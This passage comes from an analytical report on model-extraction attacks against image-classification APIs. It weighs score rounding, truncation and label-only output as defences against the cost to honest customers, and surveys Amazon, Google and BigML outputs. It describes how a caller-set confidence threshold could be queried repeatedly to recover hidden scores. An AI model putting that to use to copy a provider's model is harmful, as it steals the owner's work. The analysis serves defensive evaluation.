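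QUEEN, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, has a similar weakness. It returns false scores designed to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on these scores was no better than guessing, but an attacker who used only the labels still reached 81.2%, and the partial Bayes attack reached 84.2%.

The large comparison of defences on CIFAR-10 in the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* repeats earlier figures. Its results for rounding match those of Tang and colleagues to the last digit, and its results for QUEEN match those of Chen and colleagues, so the comparison adds no new evidence about rounding. The two sets of results also come from different targets, with accuracies of 93.70% and 92.74%, although the survey describes the comparison as fair and unified.

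The survey reports a small new experiment on a medical image classifier with 85.7% accuracy. The attacker queried it with everyday photographs and medical images of another kind. In the results table, the copy reached 34.7% with scores and 36.3% with labels alone, but the accompanying text gives 37.1% and 40.2%. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but in both versions the scores did not help the attacker, so rounding them would have given no protection against queries so poorly suited to the target.

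### Exact recovery of a network's weights

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) presented an attack that recovers a network's weights almost exactly from precise outputs, but acknowledged that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break it. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja later overcame fine rounding on small networks, but not coarser rounding. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* cites their result, along with attacks that need only labels, to conclude that limiting precision is not generally enough to prevent extraction.

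## What honest users lose and what commercial services return

Customers use confidence scores to decide how far to trust a label, so rounding or truncating the scores also withholds useful information from customers who aren't trying to copy the model. How much they lose depends on how they use the scores.

| Use of the scores | Two decimals | One decimal | Exact top-k scores | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
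| Acting automatically above a high threshold | Mostly works | No cut-off above 0.95 | Works | Impossible |
| Ranking inputs by their top score | Ties near 1 | Many ties | Works | Impossible |
| Watching for an unlikely class | Works above 0.005 | Works above 0.05 | Works if the class is in the top k | Impossible |
| Averaging several models | Mostly works | Less accurate | Works for the returned classes | Only a vote |
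| Spotting unfamiliar inputs | Probably works | Depends on the classifier | Works | Impossible |

Only the bottom right entry comes from a measurement. The others follow from what each countermeasure does to the scores.

### A review threshold at 0.995

Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort invoices. The company processes invoices automatically if their top score is at least 0.995 and sends the rest to a clerk. The table shows what happens to five hypothetical invoices.

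| True score | Correct decision | Two decimals | Decision | One decimal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9991 | Accept | 1.00 | Accept | 1.0 | Accept |
| 0.9962 | Accept | 1.00 | Accept | 1.0 | Accept |
| 0.9941 | Review | 0.99 | Review | 1.0 | Accept |
| 0.9520 | Review | 0.95 | Review | 1.0 | Accept |
| 0.9380 | Review | 0.94 | Review | 0.9 | Review |

Rounding to two decimals changes none of these decisions, because the company's threshold of 0.995 happens to be the point where the returned score switches from 0.99 to 1.00. With a threshold of 0.998, the company would wrongly accept the second invoice, and with a threshold of 0.99 it would accept everything from 0.985 upwards. If the service cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, the second invoice would come back as 0.99, and with the 0.995 threshold nearly everything would go to the clerk.

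Rounding to one decimal is much worse for this company. Suppose that out of 10,000 invoices, 6,000 score at least 0.995, another 2,500 score between 0.95 and 0.995, and the rest score lower. The company can no longer tell the first two groups apart. If it accepts both, and the scores in the second group are accurate and average 0.98, it lets through about 50 extra mistakes. If it accepts neither, the clerk has to check all 10,000 invoices instead of 4,000.

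Top-k truncation does not affect a company that uses the top score to decide which invoices to check, because that score stays exact even with k = 1. With label-only output, the company has to check every invoice or none.

### Ranking, counting and combining

Rounding harms ranking most among the highest-scoring inputs, which are the ones customers care about most. A bank might score 10,000 payments for fraud and investigate the 100 with the highest scores. If 300 payments score above 0.995, two-decimal rounding returns 1.00 for all of them, and the bank has to pick 100 of the 300 without knowing which scored highest.

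Rounding can also erase small scores that matter. If missing a disease is a thousand times worse than ordering an unnecessary test, a score of 0.004 for that disease justifies the test, but rounding to two decimals turns it into zero. The errors also add up when customers estimate totals. A thousand patients with scores of 0.004 should include about four cases, but their rounded scores add up to zero. Top-k truncation causes the same problem in a classifier that covers many diseases, because an unlikely disease is rarely among the top k.

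Rounding larger scores does little harm to their calibration, which is how closely they match actual frequencies. Rounding to two decimals moves a score by at most 0.005, so it can raise the average gap between scores and frequencies by at most that much. Rounding to one decimal can raise it by up to 0.05.

A customer who averages the scores of two models can usually tolerate rounding. If one model gives "cat" 0.54 and "dog" 0.46, and the other gives them 0.30 and 0.70, the average favors "dog" by 0.58 to 0.42. If the scores are first rounded to one decimal, the average still favors "dog", by 0.6 to 0.4. If the models return only labels, each label gets one vote and the result is a tie.

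Rounding does more harm when users combine models by multiplying their scores, which treats the models as independent sources of evidence. Suppose the first model gives "cat" 0.004 and "dog" 0.996, while the second gives "cat" 0.9999 and "dog" 0.0001. The products favor "cat" by about 40 to 1. After rounding to two decimals, each label has a zero from one of the models, so both products are zero. Replacing the zeros with the same small number only produces a tie.

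### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on birds will assign a bird species to a photograph of a brick wall. Customers can catch some of these mistakes by distrusting answers with a low top score. Tang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well this works. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. The unfamiliar pictures were surface textures for the Caltech256 and bird classifiers and traffic signs for the two CIFAR classifiers.

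With label-only output, AUROC was 0.5 on all four, which is no better than chance. This was inevitable because the detector treats every label as a score of 1, so every comparison is a tie. Top-k truncation can't change this detector's AUROC because the detector uses only the top score.

Tang and colleagues did not report AUROC for rounding, but rounding can lower it only by creating ties, and each tie loses at most half a comparison. If one-decimal rounding makes 20% of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar pictures tie, AUROC falls by at most 0.10. The drop would probably be smaller for their own classifiers, which were trained to give flat scores to unfamiliar pictures, because a top score of 0.05 is still easy to tell from 0.95 after rounding. An ordinary classifier might give a familiar picture 0.98 and an unfamiliar one 0.96, which both round to 1.0.

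Tang and colleagues' own defence, the adaptive quantizer, kept AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs at 0.8 or higher when L1 distortion of the scores was limited to 0.75. Their main security tests allowed distortion of up to 1.0. For limits up to 1.5, they claim only that detection stays "acceptable", meaning an AUROC of at least 0.7, in most cases. Part of the quantizer's advantage over rounding in those tests therefore came from changes to the scores that also make it harder for customers to spot unfamiliar inputs.

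### Why the distortion figures exaggerate the loss

Tang and colleagues also reported the largest L1 distortion that each countermeasure caused.

| Data set | Classes | One-decimal rounding | Label only | Highest possible for label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 200 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.43 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

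The last column gives the calculated limit on how much the scores can change when a bare label replaces them. If the top score is p, the total change is 2(1 − p), and p is never below 1 divided by the number of classes. The measured figures equal these limits, so on every data set the target gave almost the same score to every class for at least one photograph. The photographs came from the attacker, and most did not belong to the target's classes. An honest customer who sends suitable pictures would rarely get such an answer.

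For confident answers, one-decimal rounding and label-only output have nearly the same L1 distortion. Both turn scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 into 1, 0 and 0, for example. Rounding is still better for the customer, because a returned 1.0 means the true score was at least 0.95, whereas the score behind a bare label could be 0.97 or 0.40. The average distortion over ordinary customers' inputs would be more useful than the maximum, but it would still not reflect this difference.

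Both countermeasures at least take little computation. In Tang and colleagues' timing test, only two of the defences noticeably slowed the service, and neither was rounding or label-only output.

A service could try to spare honest customers by altering scores only for accounts that seem to be copying the model. Zhao et al. list query monitoring and altered outputs among providers' options, and name the trade-off with service quality as a problem. But Tang and colleagues point out that attackers can divide their queries among several accounts, and the attacker in their main experiment sends as many queries as an honest customer with an archive of 50,000 photographs.

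### What services returned in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues compared five providers of machine learning tools. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned high-precision scores (five decimals at BigML, 16 significant digits at Amazon). PredictionIO, an open-source framework, returned no scores.

This probably had nothing to do with protection, since PredictionIO also let users download the model. BigML offered downloads too, though an owner could instead keep a model private and charge for queries. Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not allow downloads, so copying was a bigger concern there, and anyone who could query a model could see its scores.

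Tramèr and colleagues told the affected services about their attacks in February 2016. They also suggested that many applications might need only lower-precision scores. The invoice example supports this for scores rounded to two decimals, but not to one.

Amazon Machine Learning, the service researchers attacked in 2016, no longer accepts new users. According to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, Amazon's cloud division has also stopped updating it and keeps the documentation only for existing users. It directs everyone else to SageMaker AI, a service for training models and running them on Amazon's computers. The researchers attacked models in their own accounts, so a new user can't repeat the experiment.

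### Amazon Rekognition and its adjustable filter

Amazon also sells Rekognition, a ready-made image recognition service. The AWS technical reference for its general labeling function, *DetectLabels*, gives sample scores such as 98.4629% for "lighthouse", 79.2097% for "rock" and 75.061% for "sea". The first has six decimals when written on a scale from 0 to 1. AWS does not promise a fixed precision, but if real scores resemble the samples, they are far too precise to offer meaningful protection, since even rounding to two decimals barely hurt the copies in the test by Orekondy and colleagues.

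Rekognition returns up to 1,000 labels per image by default, which is also the maximum. It omits labels that score below 55% unless the caller sets another minimum. Several labels can pass this threshold because an image can contain a lighthouse, a rock and the sea at once, and the three scores in the sample sum to about 253%. If the scores summed to 100%, the default threshold would be as strict as top-1 truncation, because only one class could exceed 55%.

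Because Rekognition's scores don't sum to 1, a user can't subtract the returned scores from 1 to find the total of the hidden ones, and knows only that each hidden label scored below the cut-off. Some returned scores also add little information. In one sample, "flower", "plant" and "tulip" all score 99.0562%, probably because the first two are broader categories that contain the third. The experiments on truncation used classifiers whose scores sum to 1, so their results may not carry over to services like Rekognition.

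Callers can lower Rekognition's minimum confidence to zero. They can do the same in Custom Labels, the version of Rekognition for models that customers train on their own images, which is closer to the services of 2016. Its default minimum is a threshold set separately for each label during training, but AWS's *DetectCustomLabels* states that a minimum of zero returns all labels. AWS presents the setting as a way to adjust precision (the share of returned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that are returned). That purpose concerns customers' needs, and the filter would not protect against copying because an attacker can switch it off.

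Letting callers set a minimum score could undo rounding. Suppose a service rounds its scores to two decimals but compares the exact score with the caller's minimum. A returned score of 0.87 means the true score is between 0.865 and 0.875. The attacker then resends the image with a minimum of 0.87. The service returns the label only if the true score is in the upper half of the range. Ten such queries, each halving the range, narrow it to a width of about 0.00001.

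The trick would work even if the service returned no scores. Starting from the full range of 0 to 1, about 17 queries would give one label's score to five decimals. For an attack that needs only one label's score per image, rounding the scores would therefore multiply the queries by at most 11, and hiding them by at most 17. An attack that needs the scores of many labels would take far more queries, because a single minimum can't halve several labels' ranges at once. To block the trick, a service has to apply the filter to the rounded score or let the model's owner, not the caller, set the minimum. Attackers don't currently need the trick against Rekognition, because it returns such detailed scores.

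A company that builds an app on its own Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels model receives the confidence scores itself and decides what to show its users. It could round the scores to two decimals or show only the label, whatever Rekognition returns. The company also knows what its users need the scores for, which Amazon generally does not.

### Google and BigML

Google Cloud gives a sample score of 0.87294734 for the label "Street" in Cloud Vision, its image recognition service. The score is apparently not rounded, since eight decimals is about what a computer prints for a number stored in 32 bits. Here too, customers choose how far to truncate the results by setting the maximum number of labels, within any limit Google Cloud imposes.

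BigML also still documents detailed scores. For neural networks, it displays the predicted class with the probabilities of all the other classes, and it treats any feature the user omits as missing, much as its trees did in 2016. For models that combine several others, BigML lets users download all the probabilities as a file.

Its decision trees give a good picture of how much more precision an attacker needs than a customer does. In BigML's *Fields Structure*, a sample tree for classifying irises has a leaf with 43 training records, all of the same species, and a confidence of 0.91799. The plain share of matching records would be 1. BigML instead uses a deliberately pessimistic figure, which is lower when a leaf has few records. The sample value matches the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval), which for a leaf whose n records all agree is

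n / (n + 1.96²)

For n = 43 this gives 0.91799. Leaves with 42 and 44 records would score 0.91620 and 0.91970, so the score reveals exactly how many records such a leaf holds. That helps an attacker who uses scores to tell leaves apart. If BigML returned the plain share, all these leaves would score 1, and those with the same label would look identical no matter how many decimals the service returned. Since January 2018, BigML has also offered probabilities, which penalize small leaves less heavily.

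Rounding the confidence to three decimals still distinguishes a leaf with 43 records from one with 42 or 44, but rounding to two decimals gives 0.92 for every such leaf with 42 to 47 records. A customer loses almost nothing, because a prediction based on 43 records deserves about as much trust as one based on 47, and a leaf with 200 records would still score noticeably higher, at 0.98.
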